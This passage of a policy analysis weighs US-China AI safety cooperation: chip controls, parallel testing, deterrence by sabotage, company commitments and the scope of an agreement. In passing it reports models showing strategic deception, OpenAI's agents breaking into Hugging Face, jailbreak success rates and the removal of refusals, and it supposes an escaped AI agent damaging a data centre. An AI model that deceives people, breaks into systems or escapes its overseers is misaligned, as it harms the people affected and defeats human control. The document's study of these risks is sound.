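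They conclude that serious talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is true of talks, since a government can attend a meeting without trusting the other side. But restraint would require each government to be fairly confident about what the other was doing, though that confidence could come from inspections instead of trust.

**Misuse of open-weight models** probably fits the assurance game when the danger is a new pathogen. Neither government wants terrorists to have one, and it could spread to either country. If one country's developers withheld a dangerous model while the other's published an equally dangerous one, the first country would give up the benefits of release and gain little protection. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) sees a small but real chance of an early deal on screening orders for synthetic DNA or requiring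 model safeguards.

China's interest in restraint is less obvious for cybercrime than for pathogens. Open models are central to its international AI strategy, so Beijing would give up something valuable by restricting them. If it expected criminals to attack mainly foreign targets, it might prefer to keep publishing open models regardless of what Washington did, though there is no good evidence that Beijing reasons this way.

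**Military AI** is the closest to a prisoner's dilemma. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that the two countries compete most genuinely over military uses, including cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Each side would want a military advantage from AI whether or not the other had one. A third contributor says that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Chinese observers worried about their country's defences but also felt more urgency about developing similar offensive tools.

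Accidents don't fit either game well, because each government can take some steps to prevent them without a promise from the other. If a hospital tests a model before using it, its patients benefit whatever happens in the other country. The same may be true of publishing research on how to control AI systems. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain by doing this alone, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer.

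Both games also treat the countries as equals, although American companies are ahead. A slowdown that froze their positions would leave China second, so Beijing might value it less than Washington would. Suppose mutual restraint were worth 2.5 to China instead of 4, with the other payoffs in the assurance game unchanged. China would then do better by racing, whether or not the United States held back. Amodei's proposal to keep chip restrictions in place during a slowdown makes this problem worse.

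### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump rejected the September calls. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said efforts to make his administration slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Trump sounded more flexible after his party lost the midterm elections. In an interview that CBS News broadcast on 8 November, he called the risks of AI manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails". He also said he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. But he did not want regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said.

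Financial Express reports that he claimed in the same interview that China has no guardrails. This is wrong, since China has issued dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, according to a ChinaFile contributor. But much of that regulation concerns online content and the market, so it does not show that Beijing would slow down its most capable developers.

Eleven days after the interview, Trump spoke against "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, but also said that AI was "almost completely good" with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). His worry about falling behind is an objection to rules that bind only American companies, so a rule that slowed both countries could address it.

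Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. He criticised Amodei's warnings about China, but he did not say in his published remarks whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on other terms. The state-run Global Times was harsher and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

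The chip restrictions are a large part of the problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with frontier safety while it limits China's access to computing power. Amodei would probably answer that safety and American leadership belong together, but Beijing has little reason to accept a safety policy whose stated purpose includes keeping China behind.

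Another Chinese position left more room for negotiation. According to the Center for American Progress, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks set two conditions: that the two sides distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that Washington first show that its rules work on American companies.

The think tank's analysts say that the United States has mostly met the condition about its own companies, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, because the audits have not begun and the federal testing framework was still secret when they wrote. The United States would have a better answer to China if it published that framework.

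### Whether one country's limits make an agreement necessary

Even though one country cannot do enough alone, the two may not need an agreement. Each could act for its own reasons, or one could deter the other. A limited measure might also be worthwhile without solving the whole problem.

Whether slowing frontier development requires a joint agreement depends largely on how long the slowdown would last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several limits that the US government could impose on its own. One would bar companies from using an AI model for AI research until some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. Another would set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

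Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, which gives a rough way to judge the first of these limits. Under a nine-month rule, American researchers would be using models roughly two months behind the best Chinese ones, while under a six-month rule they would still be about a month ahead. The comparison is rough because the lag is based on release dates, and models finish training before release. American companies could also still sell their newest models. But the comparison suggests that the United States has room for a modest slowdown without China's cooperation.

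The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require this today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its site objected that no law gives the government that power. The June export order against Anthropic shows that officials can stop a model's release quickly, but a long-term limit on research inside companies would probably need new legislation.

If American companies took Amodei's extra year or two to reach a critical capability and Chinese companies didn't slow down, China would get there first, by about five months with a one-year delay and about 17 months with a two-year delay. Few American presidents would accept that, so a slowdown of this length probably does require Chinese restraint.

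Even this calculation may overstate how fast China would catch up. One ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories follow Silicon Valley's idea of the frontier and distil some of their abilities from American models. If so, slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Nobody has established by how much, and Washington would take a large risk by relying on this effect.

Chinese action is more clearly necessary to limit the misuse of open-weight models, but China could act through its proposed export licences without promising the United States anything. An agreement would be necessary only if China refused to restrict its developers without an American commitment in return, or if the United States refused to restrict Meta and Nvidia without a Chinese one.

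US law can already regulate American laboratories. The United States would need Chinese cooperation to prevent loss of control inside one of them mainly if its safety measures delayed American companies by more than their lead over Chinese companies.

Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is also a problem for supporters of an agreement. If he means that China won't pause first, an agreement might solve this by having both sides start together. But if he means that China would keep racing whatever the United States did, a promise from Beijing would be worth little unless Washington could detect and punish cheating.

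## Alternatives to a joint agreement

If the United States cannot rely on China's commitments, it could pursue AI safety in ways that don't depend on them. Each government could regulate its own developers for its own reasons, or the United States could try to keep Chinese AI well behind American AI. Either state could threaten to sabotage a project it considered too dangerous. Companies could also make their own commitments without waiting for governments.

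### Parallel action

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces AI risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Most of the important decisions would then be domestic.

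Even without a joint agreement, talks would let experts share methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operator. Each government would also learn what precautions the other takes. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is sacrificing safety to win the AI race.

Officials wouldn't have to trust each other for this to work. If Chinese officials said they took a risk "very seriously", the Americans could ask detailed questions and judge from the answers whether anyone in Beijing had worked on it.

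Sharing safety methods can also help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan would accept this if the gain in safety were large enough compared with the gain in capability. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue over each technique.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also calls for technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know, without negotiating. The first meetings would cover cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on release might follow once the two sides had built some confidence.

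One proposed model for an alternative to a joint agreement is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. On this reading, each president had his own reasons for keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. That is a fair reading, but the statement is a weak precedent for restraint that requires major sacrifices, because it required neither side to give up anything.

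Parallel action suits measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing. It is much less effective when each government would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same. Fear of a rival can also weaken domestic rules even when nobody is negotiating. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). He signed a voluntary version less than two weeks later. Sheehan himself accepts that his approach may not be enough.

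### What each country already tests

China has done some safety testing without any commitment from the United States. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven risk areas. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. The other areas were cyberattacks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models.

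The tests applied a risk framework that the lab had written with Concordia AI. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. Once a model crosses the "yellow line", its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If the model crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025, the lab found no model above a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

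Nobody enforces these thresholds, so a Chinese company could publish the weights of a model that had crossed a red line. Beijing has the means to enforce similar thresholds. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that Chinese regulators built mainly to control online information, and says it didn't dramatically slow innovation. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks China could easily adapt its existing reviews to restrict models for safety reasons.

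The United States has weaker legal powers but better access to the most capable models. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created classified tests of cyber capabilities, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. That part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

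The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

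That silence is a problem for Sheehan's approach, which depends on each side seeing what the other does. The secrecy of the federal testing framework is also a problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September.

The centre's earlier tests of DeepSeek's models show why publishing results matters. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* reports that the model R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Users anywhere could act on the results, and DeepSeek could use them to make its next model safer.

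| Measure | Models it covers | Can it delay a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Lab's tests | 18 language models | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework | Those of any developer that adopts it | Only if the developer follows it |
| China's registration and testing rules | Models offered to the Chinese public | Yes, though mainly over content |
| US order of June 2026 | Frontier models with advanced cyber abilities, reportedly only closed ones | Yes, if the developer agrees |
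| US tests of DeepSeek | Chinese models with public weights | No |

These measures cover models from both countries, but none clearly requires a frontier developer to pass a test for catastrophic risks before release.

MacCarthy suggests how the United States could extend its own rules to Chinese open-weight models. A standards body would write tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and approved auditors would certify the models that passed. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it was certified.

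Auditors could test published weights without the developer's cooperation, which makes the plan more practical. The plan would cover most ordinary American use of Chinese models, but not private copies. American companies would lose the use of any model that failed. MacCarthy names Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal-services company Harvey among the companies using Chinese models.

### Keeping a lead over China

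Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants the United States to get further ahead before it seeks a serious agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using dangerous models, so it won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up.

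McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and that much tighter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. With a gap that large, Beijing might welcome a deal that put even modest limits on American AI, and would be afraid to cheat because better American models could help detect it. Until then, he would have Washington hold narrow talks on safety and refuse to discuss chips. His plan is an alternative to an early agreement, intended to make a later one possible.

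A longer lead could also make a US-only rule more effective. In the earlier worked example, an American safeguard protected hospitals for 4 of 24 months, or 17% of the period. With an 18-month lag, it would protect them for 75%. This assumes that the lag for open-weight models grows as much as McGuire hopes and that no American company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

McGuire gives no calculation for his estimate of 18 to 24 months. His best evidence is China's shortage of computing power. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much as US firms this year. But Chinese developers can narrow the gap in other ways. In September, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* in The Straits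 Times.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. This is true to the extent that American defenders get better tools first and use them. But a lead doesn't stop attackers from using models they have already downloaded, and it doesn't make American laboratories safer unless they give up some of it to take precautions. Bessent's view that the United States can't pause suggests that his government wouldn't ask them to give up much.

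### The November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against two of the loopholes McGuire had listed, smuggling through third countries and renting chips abroad. It took effect three days later and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

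The part on renting applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. The limit also applies to linked data centres and to access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies.

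The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is a reasonable assumption for an H100, 750 chips would take:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

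The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training in one place, but it still allows finished models to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so 750 comparable chips could run about 11 copies.

The policy also has gaps. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies can still buy the H200 under licence, although Bessent says they have ordered few because China wants to develop its own chips. The rule also ended a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government had never enforced that control, so little changed in practice.

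Chip controls affect only how capable future Chinese models can become. They also burden other countries. Holland & Knight says that chip designers based in Israel cannot obtain one of the approvals that would let them avoid a new licensing requirement.

### Beijing's reply, and the effect on open weights

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

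The rule came out days before the Shenzhen summit and during the month set for the next AI exchange. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the safety talks. There is no public evidence on whether it did.

Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish weights, which would make leakage worse. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can publish its model and let those customers supply the computing power. The timing fits this explanation, since the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023.

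Statements by Chinese developers and commentators about their motives are less clear. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. But he explained its openness as a matter of culture and of attracting talented people. According to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation contrasted China's open approach with America's closed one and called for freedom from American "AI dominance". That suggests a political motive, though Gao doesn't run an AI company.

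Other evidence suggests that chip controls are not the main reason Chinese companies release their models openly. Meta published its Llama models while facing no such controls, and Alibaba kept its newest flagship model closed in the same month that the United States tightened them. The controls probably strengthened a commercial and political preference for open release that would have existed anyway, so loosening them might not persuade Chinese companies to stop publishing their models.

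### Safety talks as a bargain over chips

Each government has reason to suspect that the other wants something besides safety. McGuire thinks Beijing uses safety talks to seek access to American technology, and he cites the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also think that if Washington used the talks to press China to restrict open models, Beijing would see a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry, particularly because the US government promotes open models at home.

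Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He sees no reason to rule out changing the controls, since they didn't stop China from building powerful AI. McGuire replies, in effect, that they have slowed China down and would slow it more if the loopholes were closed. Both claims can be true, because China could have built powerful models and still be months behind where it would have been without the controls.

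Sheehan opposes any such trade because safety work requires sustained effort, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. He would leave the talks if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted. His argument is strong for research and testing inside a laboratory, where half-hearted effort is hard to spot, but weaker for a visible commitment, such as a promise not to publish a particular model's weights.

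Keeping AI safety talks separate from chip policy will be difficult. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators are unlikely to treat his safety proposals as unrelated to his department's chip policy.

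### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a reckless bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to building an uncontrollable or dominant AI system could start by spying on the project and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physically attack the data centres.

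Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence, which requires no treaty. They think the conditions for it already exist because the major powers can sabotage each other's AI projects. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. A rival would be in danger whether such a project succeeded or its developers lost control, so it would have good reason to intervene. To make deterrence more stable, they would have states build data centres away from cities and explain how they would escalate.

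Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch, so a state might not know when to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM may require a state to strike first. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that waiting for an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems autonomously improve AI, would be too late because a rival might have little time to respond once it began.

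Whether the threat of sabotage deters a country depends heavily on detection. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous project and, if it does, a 50% chance of stopping it. The project then has a 25% chance of being sabotaged and a 75% chance of surviving. If the country running it values success at 1 and counts sabotage as a loss of 1, the expected value of going ahead is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The threat would deter that country only if the overall chance of sabotage were above 50%.

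Deterrence also conflicts with McGuire's plan. He wants a US lead of up to two years, but under MAIM a lead that large could give China a reason to attack. Deterrence would make accidents more dangerous too. If an escaped American AI agent damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake it for deliberate sabotage, and the incident channel Washington could use to explain the accident isn't ready.

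The threat could in principle restrain the largest frontier projects in either country, open or closed, because they depend on a few very large data centres. It would do nothing about misuse of models that are already public.

### Company commitments

Companies in different countries can make the same safety promises without a deal between their governments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits for severe risks and to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached those limits. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI). The British government's list of participating companies later grew to 20, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

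In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Seoul commitments. Both include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and openness about what models can and can't do. The Chinese text adds safety measures for open-source projects, while the Seoul text puts more emphasis on red lines that a model must not cross.

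The original signatories were 32 companies, counting Zhipu once, and included most of those building powerful models. That is wider coverage than a rule in either country could have. The Chinese promises may also carry more weight than their voluntary form suggests. The industry alliance behind them works under a government ministry, and Singer points out that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

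The record since then is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Vetted partners tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 before the company released the weights. But DeepSeek published R1-0528, which failed many of the US government's jailbreak tests, about five months after signing the Chinese commitments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework.

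Six American companies made new promises on 29 September 2026 when they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls should also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. If the companies follow it, the accord will cover the period before release, which the June order largely misses.

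Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, might be able to act if a company misled the public about its precautions, but it would have much less power over a company that openly dropped them.

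Companies also face the same competitive pressure as governments. A developer that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies are most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. No company's promise covers the models that other people derive from its own.

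## What a two-country agreement would cover and leave out

An agreement between the United States and China would bind only the two governments and the developers they can control, so it would have the same trouble with derivative models as the companies' own promises. How much else it missed would depend on how it defined the models it covered.

### Four ways to define the scope

The two governments could define the scope in four main ways:

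- by the developer's nationality, covering models from companies based in either country
- by training compute, covering models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations
- by tested capability, covering models that can do specified dangerous things
- by form of release, covering models whose weights the developer publishes

Defining coverage by a company's nationality would match what each government can enforce. The US chip rule of November 2026 already applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they rent computing power, so negotiators could copy its wording. But an agreement based on nationality alone would cover thousands of harmless models, and a company might avoid it by moving its headquarters to Singapore.

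Compute has a practical advantage because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so duties based on it can begin before a dangerous model exists. An article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished in July 2026 describes a band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations as a workable international reference. The proposal comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and GCSP does not endorse it. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative posed a forecasting question about training runs, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which is inside the band.

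A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI points out that regulators must either deal with a growing number of models above the threshold or keep raising it. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability, since companies with few chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet The Decoder reports that early assessments put Moonshot's Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. No Chinese model was thought to have crossed 10^26 operations by late October.

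The Strategic Foresight Group would pair its band with a second condition, that a model has demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. If a model had to meet both conditions, the agreement would not cover Kimi K3, however dangerous it proved to be, but if either were enough, Kimi K3 could qualify through a capability test. China's draft export rules of October take the second approach, so a model of Kimi K3's size would qualify on its parameter count alone.

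Tested capability is the measure closest to the harm the agreement is meant to prevent, but the result depends on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports October results from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. On one test of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, a preview of the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, most likely because both models declined tasks. On another test in the same set, GPT-6 Astra outscored Large 4, 37% to 16%. A joint test that left refusals in place could class two of the world's strongest models as harmless.

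The form of release is the easiest of the four to observe, since anyone can check whether a model's weights are available to download. But an agreement on published weights alone would leave out the closed American models at the frontier and everything companies do with a model internally. Most of the burden would fall on China. The agreement would also need to define when a release counts as public, because some developers first give the weights to approved users or let selected partners test the model.

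### Four hard cases

The table shows how each definition would apply to four models that are hard to classify if the agreement bound only the United States and China.

| Hard case | Nationality | Compute above 10^26 | Tested capability | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese open-weight model above 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered if it has a listed capability | Covered |
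| Copy altered by someone in a third country | Not covered | Not covered | May fit, but its maker isn't bound | Fits if published, but its maker isn't bound |
| Small model that a US or Chinese company trains on a large one's outputs | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the dangerous ability carries over | Covered if published |
| Mistral Large 4, from France | Not covered | Probably not covered | May fit, but Mistral isn't bound | Fits, but Mistral isn't bound |

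The Chinese model above the threshold is still hypothetical. Almost any definition would cover it, but the duties would start at different times depending on the definition. Moonshot would have to take precautions before training under a compute rule, while under a rule on published weights it might have no duties until shortly before release, when the company had already spent the money and had customers waiting.

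The altered copy is harder to cover. A rule that counted only the new training would miss it, while a rule that also counted the base model's training would cover thousands of harmless derivatives. The EU's test of whether a change is significant falls between the two, but it could still miss a copy that someone had altered to remove its refusals.

The agreement could instead require the original developer to consider what others might do with its model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release, for example by training away the refusals, and judge the risk by the most dangerous version they can produce. They would also set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. Research they cite suggests that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. This approach works well for foreseeable alterations,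 but it would work less well if someone in a third country added specialist data on pathogens that the developer never had.

Distillation defeats a compute threshold almost completely. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a student model with 8 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens needs:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations

That is about one two-thousandth of 10^26. The student may not inherit all of its teacher's abilities, but Commey lists distillation as one way an attacker could obtain an adequate substitute for a restricted model. A capability test would catch a dangerous student trained by a company in either country. For students trained elsewhere, the agreement could require the teacher's developer to detect and stop customers who extract answers in bulk. OpenAI could do this with a closed model, but Moonshot could not do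 it with Kimi K3 because anyone can run that model on their own machines to generate the training data.

Mistral Large 4 is the clearest case of a capable model from outside both countries. Mistral released its weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Artificial Analysis had ranked the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China. The preview's general score of 38 was a little below the 44 of Kimi K3 and the 46 of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best Chinese open model.

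Mistral does not appear to have published a figure for the training compute, but the hardware gives a rough one. The company trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, which is an assumption, the total was:

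4,000 × 10^15 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Each chip would have had to work nearly five times as fast to reach 10^26. Large 4 therefore probably falls below the proposed band but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Washington would still have some influence over a model released by Mistral, a French company. Hugging Face is American, so a US rule for hosting sites could force it to take down the model's main download page, but Mistral could then publish the weights from a server in France. The US government could also threaten Mistral's supply of Nvidia chips, but it would have difficulty explaining to an ally why a deal with Beijing required that.

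None of the four definitions works well alone. Compute is useful for deciding which developers must prepare before training, and capability for deciding what they may release. An agreement that combined the two would need to cover models that meet either definition, so that it didn't exclude efficiently trained or distilled models because their compute was low.

### Whether to start with open-weight models

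In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue that open-weight models would be a good first subject for a US-China agreement. Researchers anywhere can download the weights and test whether the model meets an agreed standard. With a closed model, a foreign government has to trust the developer or negotiate special access.

Loke and Casper also argue that the two countries share interests in open models. Both governments see these models as a source of innovation and growth, and a serious incident involving one could turn the public in both countries against open models. Competition over them is less obviously zero-sum, because people everywhere can build on them. Loke and Casper also think separate national rules will become harder to align the longer the two governments wait.

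MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the security of open models is a suitable subject for technical talks, because nobody has yet worked out how to make the models' safeguards last. But they oppose using the talks to press China to restrict open release, which Beijing would see as disguised containment. Chinese companies would lose a lot from such restrictions because they have used open models to embed their technology in products at home and abroad.

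Both pairs of writers would begin with technical experts and without a treaty, but they disagree about the goal. Loke and Casper hope for shared standards and perhaps red lines for closed models as well as open ones, while MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments should not aim even for shared norms for now.

Loke and Casper are right that open weights are unusually easy to check, but the check comes too late to stop a dangerous release. Outsiders also can't tell from public weights whether the developer ran the tests it promised to run before release. The check might still deter companies from breaking the rules, because outsiders would find out.

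The containment objection is strong against a rule that singles out open-weight models, but weaker against one that also covers closed models and requires the precautions each kind needs. Loke and Casper acknowledge the danger, warning that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Even an identical rule would burden Chinese developers more, because they have fewer chips to serve foreign customers themselves.

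### What each government could accept

Both governments could probably accept shared tests of AI models before release. They would agree on what to test, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or can break into a defended network, and each would make sure its own developers ran the tests. Neither would have to hand over a model, and a poor result would not automatically stop a release.

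For Washington, this would fit the voluntary testing in the June 2026 order, though that testing would have to extend to open-weight models. For Beijing, it would resemble what some Chinese companies already do. Mistral has done something similar. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral gave selected security companies and state authorities private access to test the model's cyber abilities before publishing the weights.

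Shared tests would be of little use if developers ran them only on the model as they intended to release it. The agreed tests would also have to cover a version with its refusals removed. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That rate reflects what a casual user will encounter, but it is little evidence of what a skilled group could do after removing the refusals.

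A joint list of capabilities that bar publication would be more demanding. If a model had a listed capability with its safeguards removed, the developer could not publish the weights but could still offer the model as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. Such a rule would be partly familiar in China, because Tse and colleagues already apply the Shanghai framework's red lines to the release of open weights. They would allow a staged or restricted release for models in the intermediate "yellow zone".

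China would have good reason to object if the list applied only to publication. OpenAI could keep selling access to a capability that Moonshot had to withhold from publication, and Moonshot might not have the chips to sell access on the same scale. China would probably want matching duties for closed models, such as strong controls on who may use the listed capabilities and a promise to protect the weights from theft. The United States should be able to accept these duties in principle, because its own companies already claim to take such precautions.

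The United States would have a different problem, because no general federal law lets the government forbid an American company to publish weights for safety reasons. Congress would probably have to pass one, and companies might challenge it as a limit on free speech, as a mathematician challenged US export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. The government could act more quickly against a particular model by using its export powers, but China would have little reason to rely on a measure that the next president could lift.

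The list would also need a rule for capabilities that are already public. If Mistral had published an equally dangerous model, forbidding Meta or Alibaba to publish theirs would do little to reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each release with what people can already get, and an agreement could use the same comparison to decide when to lift a ban. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. An exception for anything "already available" might let each developer go slightly further than the last, so the two governments would do better to decide jointly when to lift a ban.

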